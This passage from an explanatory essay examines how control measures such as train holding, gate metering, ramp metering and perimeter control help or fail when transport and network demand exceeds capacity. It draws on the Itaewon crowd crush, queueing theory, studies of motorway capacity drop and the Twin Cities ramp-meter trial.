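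Control measures reduce waiting more when a blockage is longer. Wilson reports tests of an optimiser on a model of Boston's Red Line, with 27 six-car trains and 30,000 passengers in the peak hour. For a ten-minute blockage, holding the trains ahead of it cut total waiting by 15%. For a 20-minute blockage, it cut waiting by 43%, and the load of the fullest train fell from 1,646 passengers to 666. Combining holding with short-turning cut waiting by only 8% in the shorter blockage but matched holding alone in the longer one. Wilson concludes that short-turning works best when the blockage is long compared with the time needed to turn a train and few stations lie beyond the turning point. In the model, controllers know in advance how long a blockage will last, but in practice they often don't.

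Holding a full train at a platform can make an overload worse, because it delays everyone on board without picking anyone up. MIT's *Transit Service Reliability* (2017), a set of lecture notes, lists several ways to choose a hold, from following the timetable to optimising passengers' total time. Optimising total time avoids holding full vehicles, which would reduce effective capacity.

### A line with more passengers than room

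Suppose 26,000 passengers an hour want to travel through the busiest section of a hypothetical metro line. The line can nominally run 24 trains an hour, each carrying 1,000 people, so after an hour 2,000 people are still waiting.

In practice, the crowd slows the trains. Passengers take longer to get on and off, and people trying to squeeze in block the doors. At 24 trains an hour, one arrives every 150 seconds. If the stop at the busiest station takes 14 seconds longer and the next train can't enter until the platform is clear, the interval grows to 164 seconds and only 22 trains get through. The number of passengers left waiting after an hour doubles to 4,000. An even-headway rule can't recover the lost trains, since all the trains are equally late and evenly spaced. Holding each one for another 14 seconds at that platform would cut service by about two more trains an hour.

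*Optimal congestion control strategies for near-capacity urban metros* (2020) traces delays to boarding and alighting at bottleneck stations, and notes that most strategies in earlier research adjust the trains without dealing with this cause.

With gate metering, staff admit only as many passengers as the trains can carry, which keeps the platforms clear enough for 24 trains an hour. This recovers the 2,000 places lost to crowding, but demand still exceeds the line's full capacity by 2,000, so that many people wait outside the gates.

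Metering's advantage grows after the peak. If demand then falls to 20,000 passengers an hour, the metered line has 4,000 spare places an hour and clears its queue in 30 minutes. The crowded line, still running 22 trains, has only 2,000 spare places an hour and needs two hours. Total delay is 1,500 passenger-hours with metering and 6,000 without it.

Staff have to limit entry at the right stations, because passengers already on a train keep their places. A train that fills up at the first few stops has no room at busy stations further along, however carefully staff there control the gates. *Enforcing Priority in Schedule-based User Equilibrium Transit Assignment* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes evening buses in Hong Kong that fill at early stops and then pass people waiting at intermediate ones. At Shahe, in Beijing's suburbs, commuters have waited up to 30 minutes to board a train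 because of crowding. To leave space for people at such stations, an operator has to hold passengers back earlier on the line, which raises a question of fairness between riders.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping the whole hypothetical line is more dangerous than stopping a single train. At 26,000 passengers an hour, a ten-minute stop adds about 4,300 people to the platforms unless staff close the gates. If most of them are at a few central stations, passengers near the platform edge may have nowhere to move when more people come down the escalators.

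Trains also need somewhere to stop. Suppose the line has 20 stations, and trains take two minutes to travel between stations and wait 45 seconds at each platform. Each train then advances one station every 165 seconds, while a new train enters the line every 150 seconds. The line would hold 22 trains in each direction but have only 20 platforms for them, so at least two trains would have to stop in a tunnel. Their passengers could become ill in the heat or try to walk out along the track. The operator can avoid this by letting a train leave a platform only when the next one is free or about to be, but that limits the line to about 22 trains an hour instead of 24. Controllers could accept that loss and apply the rule when they expect trouble.

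Closing the gates keeps more people off the platforms but leaves them in the street. Asia Economy's *When 450 People Gathered at a Bus Stop* reports that about 450 people gathered at a bus stop near a station in northern Seoul when the station suspended service during heavy rain in July 2024. Police had to direct the crowd. Pavements are next to traffic and often have no staff, so metering needs a safe place for the queue, such as a fenced square.

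People outside a station have more choices than people inside. Someone still at home can set off later, while someone already in a station can only wait, change route or leave (Zhuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). *Passenger Route and Departure Time Guidance under Disruptions*, the paper that makes this point, describes an optimiser that recommends a route and departure time to each passenger during a disruption. On a model of Beijing's network, it cut total travel time by 50.9% compared with no guidance. Real passengers may ignore such advice, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. Even so, a message that reaches people before they leave home reduces queues both at the gates and on the street.

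### Itaewon, 29 October 2022

The crowd crush in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, shows what can happen when a fallback depends on a person's decision. During Halloween celebrations, it killed 159 people in a narrow alley near the metro station while trains were still bringing people to the area.

More than 43,000 people left Itaewon Station in the four hours before the crush, an average of about 180 a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Subway official booked for allegedly ignoring train no-stop order* (2022). Police believed most of them had used the two exits that led directly to the alley. At 9 p.m. a caller told police the crowd was "on the verge of a major accident", according to a transcript published by Reuters. Asia Economy's *Deployed with Support from Gyogidae and Gidongdae* gives the official time of the disaster as 10:15 p.m.

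Trains could have passed the station without stopping, but the police and the metro operator disagree about when anyone asked for this. Cho's *Failure to Manage Crowds at Itaewon Station* reports both accounts. The police say that the head of the local emergency call room made the request at about 9:39 p.m. and that the operator did not accept it. The operator says the police first asked about it around 11:11 p.m., roughly an hour after the crush.

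The difference matters because, at the average rate, about 6,500 people would have left the station between 9:39 and 10:15. If the police account is right, skipping the station could have kept thousands from arriving there, although some would have walked from neighbouring stations. If the operator's account is right, the request came too late to prevent anything. In either case, people already in the alley would have needed help to get out, and trains that skipped the station could not have taken anyone home.

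Investigators thought both sides were responsible for managing the crowd, and named the head of the call room and the station manager as suspects. The station manager had the authority to request that trains skip the station, and metro employees told investigators that the manager obviously should have done so. The police also accused a more senior metro official on duty at the station of ignoring a superior's order to consider it. These are allegations, but they suggest that several people could have started the process that night without waiting for the others.

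In October 2026 a special commission on the disaster released interim findings that the police had also sent no one in response to 11 emergency calls, although they had previously claimed to have responded to four (Park, 2026, *We Might Be Crushed to Death*). Of the 120 officers in the area, 49 were drug detectives, and there was no mobile unit for crowd control. The commission's findings may change, because it has until 16 September 2027 to finish its work (Hyun, 2026, *'44 minutes before rescuers reached her'*). In September 2024 a court gave three police officers prison sentences, the first convictions of officials over the disaster (Kim, 2024, *South Korean court gives prison sentences to 3 police officers*).

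Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco had more requests than they could answer, but the decision at Itaewon required only one instruction to the trains. People had warnings and the means to act, but no agreed number of passengers at which someone had to. Fixing that number in advance would have left less room for dispute.

Gate metering would have been the wrong fallback at Itaewon. It protects a platform from crowds entering from the street, but at Itaewon people were arriving by train and the danger was in the street. Limiting entry to the station would have kept people near the alley. An automatic rule that counted only the people on the platform could have missed the danger.

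Seoul now uses station skipping for Halloween crowds. On 31 October 2026, trains began passing Itaewon without stopping at 11:47 p.m., according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘핼러윈 인파 혼잡’ 지하철 이태원역 무정차 통과* (2026). The district office sent an emergency message saying that the entrances were closed and asking people to use the adjacent stations.

### Learned controllers in simulation

A learned controller could adjust the gates at many stations at once, which is difficult for staff who can see only their own platform. In 2018 Jiang and colleagues tried this for the peak hours of a metro line in Shanghai. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, records how well each one works in each situation and gradually chooses the better ones more often. According to *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022), the program receives the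 current demand, the train times, the free space on the trains and the capacity of the platforms, then sets the rate at which each station admits passengers.

In simulation, this left fewer passengers stranded and eased crowding at certain stations. *Urban flows prediction from spatial-temporal data using machine learning* (2019) gives public safety as one of the study's aims. The study is directly relevant to overload because it includes the limits of both trains and platforms. But a controller rewarded only for reducing the number of people stranded on platforms could score well by leaving them in the street, so its designers would have to count the queue outside as well.

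Researchers have done far more work on bus holding. In *Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding*, Dong and Gayah (2026) trained a controller on a simulated university shuttle route with 13 stops and five buses. After each stop, the controller chose a hold of 0, 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Its inputs were the distances to the buses ahead and behind and a description of each stop, which a large language model had helped to prepare before training. Dong and Gayah compared the controller with no control and with a tuned version of a well-known rule that holds a bus when it gets too close to the one in front.

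| Control | Mean wait | Bunching events in two hours | Average hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 minutes | 66 | 0 seconds |
| Fixed headway rule | 3.38 minutes | 31.5 | 12 seconds |
| Learned controller | 2.57 minutes | 9.7 | 25 seconds |

The learned controller cut the average wait by 24% compared with the rule, but held buses for twice as long. It also had information about the bus behind. An even-headway rule also uses that information, so it would have been a harder baseline to beat.

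The simulation limited each bus to 80 passengers, but demand was too light to test that limit. About six people a minute arrived along the whole route. Even if each had ridden for 25 minutes, buses would have carried only 30 people on average. The results show that learning can reduce bunching, but they provide almost no evidence about overload.

The controller was also less effective on a route it had not been trained on. When it was moved to a second route without retraining, it reduced the average wait by 11% compared with no control, while a controller trained on that route from the start reduced it by 23%. An emergency can make a familiar route as different from the training conditions as a new route would be, and there is no time to retrain.

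Training a controller on a live route can make service worse at first. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, simulated a 43-stop bus route in Chengdu during the morning peak. A controller that learned while running the buses initially made the intervals between buses less regular than no control did, and the researchers estimate that passengers would have had about 40 days of poor service. Their alternative learns from ordinary GPS records. A bus delayed by traffic reaches the next stop late, much as if someone had held it, so the method treats random delays in the records as holds and learns from what happened next.

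Their baseline was again a simple headway rule. For the same regularity, the controller trained on records needed about 25% less holding. It also reached a lower minimum variation in headways, 104 seconds against 114. Shen and colleagues limited each bus to 100 passengers and tested some changes in demand, but they did not set out to test a sustained overload. The GPS records also came from the simulator, so it is still unclear whether the method can cope with the gaps and errors in real records.

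*Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes pilots that tested holding on Chicago buses, beyond simulation. An operator would want much stronger evidence before letting a learned controller directly control gate metering, because a mistake there could cause a crush.

### Designing the degraded mode

An operator first has to know how crowded the platforms are. Washington's metro can estimate this from fare cards and train positions, but the calculation runs overnight, too late for operators to act on it. Fiorista, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Circuit Television Data as an Emergent Data Source*, tested learned image-recognition models on footage from 18 cameras on the network's platforms. They conclude that cameras can supply estimates in real time. The learned system only measures the crowd, and a fixed rule or a person can decide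 how to respond.

Choosing the trigger is harder. Fiorista and colleagues found no standard thresholds for crowding, so they called a platform's crowding "high" when it exceeded 98% of the values recorded there on weekdays in 2023. That meant more than 518 people on one platform at Metro Center and more than 180 on one at Dupont Circle. A percentile measures how unusual a crowd is, not how dangerous it is, so a platform that is dangerously full every evening would rarely count as "high". The trigger should therefore depend on the platform's usable area and the width of its exits. At a station like Itaewon, it should also depend on how many people are leaving and the state of the streets outside.

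The fallback mode needs a lower threshold for stopping than for starting. Suppose 100 people a minute arrive at a platform and a train with room for 200 comes every 2.5 minutes. If metering starts at 600 people and stops below 600, the next train takes the count down to 400 and the gates open again. Two and a half minutes later there are 650 people on the platform. Staff would have to open and close the gates with every train.

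If staff instead start metering at 600 and continue until the count just before a train arrives falls to 300, the gates switch less often. Admitting 60 people a minute lets in 150 between trains, so the count falls by 50 with each train and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. By then 600 people are waiting outside, and opening the gates fully would send them all to the platform and bring the count back to 900. The rule for ending metering therefore has to include the queue outside, and staff should raise the admission rate gradually.

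The decision to end a fallback sometimes depends on an inspection instead of a count. SBS Star's *Carbon Dioxide Leak at Anam Station on Subway Line 6* (2026) reports that after carbon dioxide escaped at the Seoul station in June 2026, trains passed without stopping until the operator had ventilated the station and confirmed that it was safe. Normal service resumed about 20 minutes after the leak.

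Any learned controller should work within limits it cannot change. Dong and Gayah's controller, for example, could not hold a bus for more than 60 seconds, even if it rated a longer hold more highly. On a metro, the limits could forbid holding a full train, sending a train into a tunnel without a free platform ahead, or admitting more people than the platform can safely take. They should also cap the queue outside. When the crowd on the platform and the queue outside both reach their limits, no gate setting is safe, and the operator has to turn people away before they reach the station or send trains past it.

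A controller could stay within all its limits and still hold the wrong trains all evening, so the operator also needs a simple rule to fall back on. The system should switch to this rule automatically when data is missing, when demand exceeds anything in the training data, or when the controller keeps reaching its limits. For holding trains, the even-headway rule is a reasonable choice. In Wilson's model of the 20-minute blockage, holding each train at only one station cut waiting time by 42%, compared with 43% when the optimiser could hold trains at every station. For gates, the simplest rule is a fixed admission rate for each station, calculated in advance from the number of trains still running.

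Staff will still need to manage long blockages. According to MIT's notes, controllers handled major disruptions case by case, using judgment and experience. This lets them respond to situations nobody planned for, but Itaewon shows the danger of making every protective step wait for agreement. A station manager could have standing authority to order trains to pass the station without stopping, and the system could give that order automatically if the crowd exceeds a hard limit and nobody responds within two minutes. Staff could still cancel the order, for instance to let trains collect people from a crowded street.

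The operator should use the simple rules regularly, as AWS advises for fallbacks. A line could run on the even-headway rule every Tuesday and use metering at its busiest station each weekday morning. Human controllers would then know how both rules behave before a crowded night, and the operator could check whether the learned controller still does better on the other days.

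## Two views on whether control can replace capacity

On the invented metro line, 4,000 people are still waiting after an hour. Metering at the gates could remove 2,000 of them from the queue, because they are waiting as a result of crowding. The other 2,000 are waiting because the operator doesn't have enough trains. People who want to build more capacity think most real shortages come from a similar lack of capacity, while people who want better control think a large part of them comes from problems like crowding that control could prevent.

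Good theory supports both views. Most of it concerns fixed rules that respond to measured queues or traffic, but the limits it establishes also apply to optimisers and learned controllers.

### A limit on every policy

Suppose a system can serve at most *m* units an hour while *a* units arrive, and *a* is larger than *m*. After *t* hours, *a* × *t* units have arrived and at most *m* × *t* have left. The backlog equals the starting backlog plus arrivals minus departures, so:

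backlog after *t* hours ≥ starting backlog + (*a* − *m*) × *t*

The metro line has 26,000 arrivals an hour and room for 24,000, so the queue must grow by at least 2,000 people an hour. The proof holds however the operator decides whom to serve, even if the operator is a learned controller with a perfect forecast. The operator can shorten the queue by turning people away, but those people still don't travel.

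The result depends on *m* being a true ceiling, in the same units as demand. A road's limit is in vehicles but its demand is in people, so carpooling lets more commuters travel within the same limit. The proof also takes the arrivals as given. Advocates of control accept the algebra, but they argue that many systems run well below *m* when crowded, and that operators can often change when demand arrives.

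### The capacity region

A network has no single *m*, because its parts compete. In *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, Tassiulas and Ephremides (1992) studied radio networks in which only certain sets of links can transmit at the same time. The capacity region of such a network is the set of combinations of arrival rates that some policy could keep up with.

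A road junction has the same structure, since two crossing roads can't both have a green light. Suppose the north road can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour on a permanent green and the east road 1,200. Ignoring the time lost when the lights change, the junction can cope if:

north arrivals ÷ 1,800 + east arrivals ÷ 1,200 ≤ 1

With 900 vehicles an hour from the north and 500 from the east, the sum is about 0.92, so the junction has enough capacity. A badly timed signal can still cause a growing queue. If it gives the north road 40% of the green time, only 720 of the 900 vehicles get through each hour, and the queue there grows by 180 an hour.

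Tassiulas and Ephremides found a policy that avoids such failures. At each moment, the controller multiplies the length of each queue by the rate at which it could discharge, then serves the permitted combination of queues with the largest total. With 20 vehicles waiting in the north and 25 in the east, it compares 20 × 1,800 = 36,000 with 25 × 1,200 = 30,000 and gives the north road the green. When traffic has to pass through several queues in turn, the controller replaces queue length with the difference in length between the sending and receiving queues. Engineers call this version backpressure, because a long queue ahead lowers the priority of sending more traffic into it.

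The policy keeps every queue bounded for any demand strictly inside the capacity region, and it doesn't need to know the arrival rates. No other policy can handle a larger region. This is a strong result for control because a simple fixed rule can use all of a network's capacity. But the rule can be hard to apply. According to *Coordination and Resilience in Wireless Ad Hoc and Sensor Networks*, finding the best combination of links may take heavy computation and require central coordination.

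The same theory also shows where control stops helping. *Queueing Delay Minimization in Overloaded Networks* (2023) defines a network as overloaded when no policy can guarantee a bounded backlog. By that definition, the junction with the badly timed signal isn't overloaded, and its engineers should fix the timing before widening the road.

### Choosing who waits

If arrivals from the north rise to 1,200 an hour, the sum at the junction is 1.08 and no signal timing can keep up with them, though the engineers can still choose which queue grows.

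| Aim | Growth of north queue per hour | Growth of east queue per hour | Total growth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve as many vehicles as possible | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Make both queues grow equally | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Keep the east road clear | 150 | 0 | 150 |

*Receiver-Based Flow Control for Networks in Overload* (2012) states that throughput equals arrivals minus the rate at which queues overflow. By this measure, the equal split serves 20 fewer vehicles an hour than the first option, because a second of green lets more vehicles through on the faster north road.

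Georgiadis and Tassiulas (2006), in *Optimal overload response in sensor networks*, studied what a network should do once demand lies outside the region, using the example of a field of sensors that pass data to a few gateways. In an earlier version, *Most balanced overload response in sensor networks* (2005), they looked for the response that spreads the overload most evenly while the largest possible amount of data still reaches the gateways. To spread it most evenly, the network first makes the worst overload at any node as small as it can, then the next worst, and so on. They showed that backpressure can achieve this balance, so engineers may not need a separate emergency rule.

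An even spread is only one possible aim. In *Dynamic overload balancing in server farms*, Paschos, Tassiulas and colleagues attach a penalty to the growth of each server's queue and minimise the total. The penalties they offer differ in how heavily they count the fastest-growing queues. Someone has to choose one of these penalties before the mathematics can find the best policy for it.

The central point for advocates of building more capacity is that when demand exceeds what the infrastructure can serve, a better algorithm can change who goes without service and somewhat reduce their number, but cannot reduce it to zero.

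### Why a crowded motorway carries less

When a queue forms at a motorway bottleneck, such as a merge or the loss of a lane, fewer vehicles an hour get through than just before. Traffic engineers call this the capacity drop. The theory so far does not account for it, because it treats each link's capacity as fixed.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, review measurements of the capacity drop that range from 3% to 18% across sites. At one merge, the drop varied from 5% to 18%. *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) puts the typical drop at about 10%, and *Hysteresis Behind A Freeway Bottleneck With Location-Dependent Capacity* (2024) uses 8% as a rough average.

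Han and colleagues explain the loss with drone footage of two busy stretches of road in Nanjing, where vehicles joining and leaving cross each other's paths. After braking, perhaps because someone has cut in, a driver sometimes starts to accelerate later than they could. The gap that opens ahead of the car passes through the bottleneck unused. In their example, two cars were 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late. At the highest flow recorded at the first site, 2,080 vehicles an hour in each lane, a car passes every 1.7 seconds, so a delay of 3.5 seconds can waste room for up to two cars. If one car in 12 wasted room for one car, the flow would fall by about 8%.

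Some of these gaps shrink again when a car further ahead also hesitates, because the slowdown it causes travels back through the traffic and uses up part of the gap behind. Han and colleagues think this explains why a queue that stays at a fixed bottleneck discharges more traffic than a jam that moves backwards along the road.

A motorway might carry 6,000 vehicles an hour until a queue forms and 5,520 afterwards, a drop of 8%. If 5,800 arrive each hour, traffic can flow freely all morning. But if heavy braking starts a queue, only 5,520 get through each hour, and the queue grows by 280 vehicles an hour although demand hasn't changed. It won't clear until demand falls below 5,520. Overloaded computer services get stuck in a similar way, though the cause is retries rather than cars accelerating late.

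The usual remedy is ramp metering, in which traffic lights on the entry ramps limit the rate at which cars join. *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop* describes avoiding or delaying the drop as an important reason for metering. A queue on the motorway can also block exits upstream of the bottleneck and trap drivers who weren't going through it, so preventing the queue can save more than the capacity lost in the drop.

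In *Relation between traffic density and capacity drop at three freeway bottlenecks*, Chung, Rudjanakanoknad and Cassidy (2007) found that a marked rise in traffic density always came before the capacity drop, and that the density at which the drop happened was reproducible at each site. Engineers could therefore use density as a warning sign, with a metering rule that acts before capacity is lost. Acting early seems especially important where a road loses a lane. In the model from *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025), traffic falls to the reduced flow as soon as congestion starts there, and that state is the most stable one.

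Small gains in capacity at a bottleneck can greatly reduce congestion. *Hysteresis Behind A Freeway Bottleneck* simulated a road whose bottleneck had lost 8% of its capacity. Raising the remaining capacity by 3%, which recovered about a third of the loss, almost completely cleared the congestion.

However, Han and colleagues cite a serious objection from Kim and Coifman, who argued in 2013 that the high flow before a breakdown exceeds the road's real capacity. In their view, drivers who have just merged briefly accept very short gaps and then drop back to a normal distance, so the flow falls only to what the road could sustain all along. If so, the motorway's nominal capacity was never as high as 6,000, and metering cannot sustain that flow for hours. The drone evidence of wasted gaps suggests that at least part of the loss is real, but how much can be recovered probably differs from site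 to site.

### When too many cars enter a city

City streets can lose far more than 8%. *Improving City Mobility through Gridlock Control* (Daganzo, 2005) treats a district as a reservoir that vehicles enter, cross and leave. In a street network, as in a baggage hall or a restaurant, crowding slows everyone down, and beyond some point the number leaving per hour starts to fall. At a supermarket checkout, by contrast, the number of customers served per hour hardly depends on how many are in the shop.

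Let *n* be the number of vehicles inside and *G*(*n*) the number that leave per hour. *G* rises to a maximum at a critical number of vehicles, then declines until it reaches zero, when nothing can move. If *f* vehicles enter each hour, then:

rate of change of *n* = *f* − *G*(*n*)

Below the critical number of vehicles, a few extra vehicles raise the outflow, so the district corrects itself. Once the district passes that number, a few more lower the outflow, which causes vehicles to accumulate and reduces the outflow further. Daganzo calls this range gridlock, even while traffic is still moving.

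Under Daganzo's rule, the controller admits every vehicle while the district holds fewer than the critical number. At the critical number, it admits one vehicle for each that leaves, and above that number it admits none. Daganzo states, without giving the proof, that no other rule lets more vehicles finish their trips by any given time. The rule needs only a count of the vehicles inside, not a forecast, so it is much more robust than a plan based on where everyone intends to drive.

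He illustrates it with a ring road where cars can enter faster than they leave once it is crowded. In a version with invented figures, the ring works best with 1,000 cars on it, when 8,000 cars an hour reach their exits. At 5,000 cars, traffic stops completely. Another 40,000 drivers want to get on at once. As the ring fills, the entry and exit rates both fall in proportion to the room left, and the entry rate stays a quarter higher than the exit rate.

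| Hours since start | Cars on the ring without control | Exits per hour without control | Total exits without control | Total exits with metering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 4,900 | 6,300 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 2,900 | 10,100 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 1,100 | 13,800 | 32,000 |

Without control, only about 16,000 of the 40,000 cars ever get off the ring, whereas metering gets all of them on within five hours. Metering does not add capacity. It keeps the ring at the 8,000 cars an hour it could always carry, as the backlog proof requires, even though after four hours cars are leaving the metered ring more than seven times as fast as the uncontrolled one. The example is extreme, because real drivers would turn round or stay at home long before the ring jammed.

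In a city, engineers call this method perimeter control, a form of admission control. *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which traffic lights on the border of a zone divide each cycle between traffic going in and traffic coming out. If a light has a 90-second cycle and the inbound share falls from 50% to 30%, inbound drivers get 27 seconds of green instead of 45. The computer adjusts the shares as the number of vehicles in the zone changes. Zurich has long used the speed of its buses to decide how much traffic to admit to the centre.

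The held-back cars still take up road space, so Daganzo proposes keeping queues where few people want to get off the road and keeping traffic moving where destinations are densest. A city whose destinations are spread evenly has no obvious place for the queue.

### The Yokohama data

The argument for perimeter control depends on whether a whole district has a stable curve like *G*. A single street doesn't, since its flow depends on signals and on the queue in the next street. Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008), in *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams*, tested the idea on about 10 square kilometres of central Yokohama, using December 2001 data from 500 road detectors and 140 taxis with GPS.

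Plots from single detectors were scattered. When the researchers averaged all the detectors, the points fell along one curve, which was the same on a weekday and at a weekend, in the morning and in the evening. Flow was highest when vehicles covered the detectors about 30% of the time, or roughly 55 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and the average speed was about 13 km/h. At around 5 p.m. on the weekday, the streets held more vehicles than that and carried fewer per hour. At the weekend, the number of vehicles never rose above the level at which flow was highest.

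The detectors covered only some streets, so the researchers used the taxis to check the rest. They used clues such as hazard lights and parking brakes to identify which taxis had passengers, because empty taxis drive around looking for fares. The taxi data produced a similar curve. The total distance driven per completed trip also stayed close to 2.3 kilometres all day, so more movement in Yokohama meant more arrivals, rather than more cars circulating without reaching their destinations.

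This is good evidence that rush-hour traffic had pushed the district past its best point, but not that perimeter control would have brought it back, because nobody limited entry during the study. Geroliminis and Daganzo also note that drivers looking for parking, unlike taxis, add to the traffic near the end of their trips, though they expected the effect to be small in this district. *Properties of a well-defined Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram for urban traffic* warns against expecting such a tidy curve everywhere, because the curve depends on how vehicles are distributed across the network. If one half of a district is jammed and the other half is empty, the average number of vehicles is a poor predictor of the flow.

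### Moving demand to another hour

Control can also help a system whose capacity does not fall when it is crowded. Suppose a power grid can deliver a constant 100 units an hour, and demand over six hours is 60, 80, 140, 120, 80 and 60 units. The grid would fall 60 units short over the two peak hours. If customers moved those 60 units of demand to the quieter hours, which have 120 units to spare, the grid could serve everyone without a new power station.

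A metro line would eventually serve the same passengers whether they queued or some agreed to travel earlier or later, because those in the queue would board later trains. But queuing would take 140 hours of their time in total. Passengers who changed their travel times could spend those hours elsewhere, though their trips would be less convenient. The operator would also avoid the crowding that a queue causes.

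Rescheduling cannot lower the peak below the average demand. In the example, total demand is 540 units over six hours, or 90 an hour. With a capacity of 85 an hour, the system could serve at most 510 units in that time, leaving 30 unserved however people rearranged their plans. This is the backlog proof applied to the whole period instead of to each hour.

Much therefore depends on how long people can postpone using power. Heating water can be delayed overnight, so the relevant figure is average demand over a day. In Texas in February 2021, the shortage lasted almost three days, and families could not wait that long to heat their homes. Average demand was above what the remaining power stations could supply over any period that people could have waited.

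### Whether control delays construction

People who want to build more capacity also worry that good control hides a shortage. When a city limits the traffic entering its centre, the streets there move faster, but drivers wait in the suburbs instead. On the PJM grid, payments to customers who cut their use held down the recorded peak in July 2026. A planner who took that peak as the true demand would order too few power stations.

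Demand can also outgrow the gain from control before new capacity is built. If metering raises the motorway's flow from 5,520 to 6,000 vehicles an hour, an increase of 8.7%, and demand grows by 2% a year, the gain lasts just over four years. A major road or rail line can easily take longer than that to plan and build. A city that starts planning only when metering is no longer enough will have years of queues. It will also have less margin, because a system that needs metering every day to stay at its maximum flow has no spare capacity when the metering fails.

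These arguments favour planning early, but control is still useful. Delaying a large project by four years saves money and gives planners time to see whether demand grows. Metering can also make a shortage easier to see. A crowd spread across a city centre is hard to measure, but an operator can count the cars held at a signal or the people outside a gate. The shortage stays hidden only if the operator leaves those queues out of its performance figures.

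### Whether new capacity fills up

Advocates of control object in turn that building new roads attracts new traffic, an effect economists call induced demand. Widening a road makes driving on it quicker, so people drive more until congestion slows it again.

*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) measured the effect in 228 US metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Planners may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so a simple comparison can't separate cause from effect. Duranton and Turner therefore used the part of each area's road network that could be predicted from a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, the railway lines of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Those explorers could hardly have anticipated modern traffic, so their routes are probably related to it only through the roads that later followed them.

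With this method, a 10% increase in the length of interstate lanes led to 10.3% more driving on them. Simpler methods gave estimates of 8.6% and 10%. Traffic per lane therefore returned to about its original level.

| Source of the new interstate traffic | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| More driving by households | 9–39% |
| More trucks and commercial driving | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
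| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0–10% |

The low figure for diversion is surprising because many planners justify new roads by the traffic they will take off old ones. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport reduced driving, and concluded that charging for road use was the main remaining option for reducing congestion.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian US think tank, objects in *Can Increasing Highway Capacity Be Effective?* that if such a law held, every freeway system would be badly congested, whereas congestion varies widely even among the largest US metropolitan areas. This doesn't refute the finding, because if traffic grows in proportion to road space, a city that builds roads stays about as congested as before.

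Despite this finding, refusing to build would not have prevented the congestion. Interstate lanes in the average area grew by only 12% between 1983 and 2003, while traffic on them more than doubled, so new lanes can account for only a small part of the growth in traffic. A wider road that is as slow as before still carries more of the trips and deliveries that people wanted to make, so widening it serves demand even though it does not shorten the queue.

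Induced demand should also count against the remedy that advocates of control propose. If metering makes a trip quicker overall, more people will want to make it. This is an inference, because Duranton and Turner measured added lanes, not better signals, but drivers respond to how long a trip takes and have no reason to care how the city shortened it. Road pricing avoids the problem because the charge replaces delay in discouraging extra trips. Applying the road results to power grids would also require separate evidence, since households in Texas needed heat that February regardless of how many power stations the state had built.

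### Dividing a shortage into its parts

Advocates of building and of control can agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about a particular line or road. When demand is above nominal capacity, the shortage has two parts:

shortage = (demand − nominal capacity) + (nominal capacity − effective capacity)

Reducing the first bracket requires construction or lower demand, while better operation can reduce the second. The answer changes quickly with demand on the motorway that carries 6,000 vehicles an hour before a queue forms and 5,520 afterwards.

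| Demand per hour | Growth of the queue per hour | Part that control could recover | Part that was never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,800 | 280 | 280 (100%) | 0 |
| 6,300 | 780 | 480 (62%) | 300 |
| 7,500 | 1,980 | 480 (24%) | 1,500 |

In the top row, demand is below nominal capacity, so preventing the first queue solves the whole problem. In the bottom row, perfect metering would leave three-quarters of the shortage in place. Metering could therefore look like a substitute for construction in a trial on a road like the first and useless on a road like the last, even if it recovered as much lost flow as possible on both.

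The split is only as reliable as the figure for nominal capacity. If Kim and Coifman are right that the flow before a breakdown can't last, the motorway's true capacity is nearer 5,520 and much of the "recoverable" part disappears. An operator can settle this only by trying to hold the flow just below the breakdown point for several hours.

Some capacity exists but is out of service, like the power plants on the PJM grid that were down for planned work in October 2026. Better control, in the form of scheduling, could have kept some of those plants running through the warm days, although someone would have had to decide this weeks earlier. But every plant needs maintenance, and if warm weather keeps spreading into spring and autumn, owners will have fewer weeks for it. Once there are too few weeks to maintain every plant, PJM will need more plants.

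## How much capacity control has recovered in practice

Planners can calculate how much capacity better control should recover, but measuring the actual gain requires changing the control on a working system. Minnesota switched off a control it had used for decades, and Chicago added a new one to two bus routes. Evidence from New York, California and the data-centre industry is less direct, because several things changed at once or the trials were small.

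### Minnesota turns off its ramp meters

By 2000, the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and Saint Paul had 440 ramp meters. Their software followed a fixed rule, holding back traffic on groups of ramps to keep the flow at each bottleneck below a threshold, usually about 2,220 vehicles an hour in each lane. If a queue formed anyway, the software tightened the limits. Waits on some ramps reached 20 minutes, and a state senator campaigned to turn the meters off. In *Metering Motoring* (streets.mn, 2014), the transport researcher David Levinson writes that the state's engineers believed turning them off would be "catastrophic". The legislature insisted on a trial shutdown, which began on 16 October 2000.

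The state hired the consultancy Cambridge Systematics to measure the effect. *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* compares five weeks with the meters on to five weeks with them off, on test stretches of four motorways.

| Peak-period average | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the motorway | 86 km/h | 74 km/h |
| Time to drive the test stretch | 10.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Time on the entry ramp | 2.6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
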